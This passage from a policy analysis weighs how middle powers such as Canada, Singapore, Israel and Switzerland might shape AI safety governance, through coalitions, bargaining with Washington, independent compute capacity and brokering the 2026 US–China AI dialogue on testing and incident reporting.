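Some advisers want middle powers to form their own coalition for AI safety. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 at which most speakers could not be named. One advocate said staff at American frontier companies were worried about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to act because they did not consider the US government reliable. The best argument for a coalition is that it could start without either superpower. Members could agree on tests and block the sale of models that had not passed them.

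Another adviser at the meeting said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. But more members would help only if they controlled something the leading developers needed, such as a large market, Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips. The four countries' own markets are small by comparison. Carney had reportedly agreed that week that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

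Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends bargaining with Washington instead. It argues that the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China and should give them access to AI in return for their help. Like Leicht, it suggests that allies build data centres for American companies, and adds that they could invest in those companies and support American foreign policy. In exchange, they should ask for the same commercial terms as American customers and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought advises middle powers not to develop frontier models themselves.

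This plan is weak if Washington refuses. Forethought proposes that allies should then be willing to turn to China, and ultimately to sell it the chips and equipment they now supply to the United States. Canada and Israel could hardly make that threat credibly, because they depend on the United States for defence. Singapore has better relations with China, but its data centres depend on American chips. Investing in AI companies also offers limited protection. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, was already an investor in Anthropic when the June 2026 order cut off foreign users.

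Forethought also worries that the United States might break its promises once it no longer needed allies. It suggests that the allies ask for the means to disable American data centres, or for superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other countries. It concedes that the second idea might require the United States to permanently hand power to AI, which few American politicians would accept.

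Leicht argues that the right offer also depends on what the great powers want from AI. If they treat it mainly as a weapon, they will share it only with partners that are hard to replace and can prevent leaks. If they treat it as an export, a country mostly needs money to buy it. Middle powers would be in the hardest position if the United States guarded its models while China sold similar ones cheaply.

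American policy was mixed in November 2026. The government tightened controls on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, but President Trump suggested it might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Israel's military ties would help it most if Washington guarded its models, while Singapore would do better if Washington sold them freely.

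Bargaining for access can also conflict with restraint. A country that gets access by helping the United States win a race is in a weak position to ask Washington to slow down. Forethought nonetheless suggests demanding a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, though it expects that Washington might refuse.

Independent capacity would let a government keep running open models through another American suspension. It could then negotiate without worrying that its hospitals or courts would lose a service they need. The main objection is that this capacity still depends on American chips, which need replacing every few years. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy replacements.

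New capacity for training large models would also raise f and C in the condition above. Capacity for running existing models would cause less trouble, because the draft allows this use under supervision. Canada could therefore make an agreement easier to accept by reserving most of its planned 500 megawatts for running models, though that would not suit Cohere.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

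On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans use Trump's term "super intelligence" and the Chinese use "AI".

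In November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

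That agreement may be narrower than it sounds. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions". The Chinese statement in the same article says AI should remain under human control but does not mention weapons. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

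The United States and China have not moved towards limits on frontier development. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

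The dialogue now lets American and Chinese officials exchange proposals directly, so a broker's access to both sides is less valuable. They don't need a neutral city either, since Trump and Xi held their three meetings of 2026 in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Singapore and Switzerland would have to offer something the two governments could not easily produce together.

Singapore's best chance to act as a broker is through work on testing. If the United States and China exchange testing methods, they will need a way to tell whether differing results come from the models or from the tests. Singapore has dealt with this problem in its joint exercises, and researchers from both countries already attend its conferences. Canada could contribute to the same work through its own institute, and Carney could use his contacts with Xi to learn which parts of a proposal China might accept. Israel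 is a much less likely broker because it depends heavily on Washington.

If the two powers wanted their agreement to cover all other countries, Switzerland could use its June 2027 summit to work out what those countries wanted in return for joining. It would first need some sign from Washington that a wider agreement was welcome, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggested that it was not.

Great powers can move quickly without a broker once they are talking, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In June 1963, their diplomats signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a hotline. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but the governments there had no say in the messages. Less than two months later, the two countries and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Eight non-aligned countries, including Sweden, had proposed a compromise on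 monitoring the year before, but the three powers avoided the hardest monitoring problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. More than a hundred other states joined the treaty afterwards.

The AI channel could still fail. It depends heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi, and China has threatened to retaliate against the latest American chip controls. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the two governments stopped talking after a serious AI incident, a country that both still trusted to pass on a warning would become more useful. Singapore and Switzerland could prepare now by agreeing with both governments whom to call and how to verify a warning.
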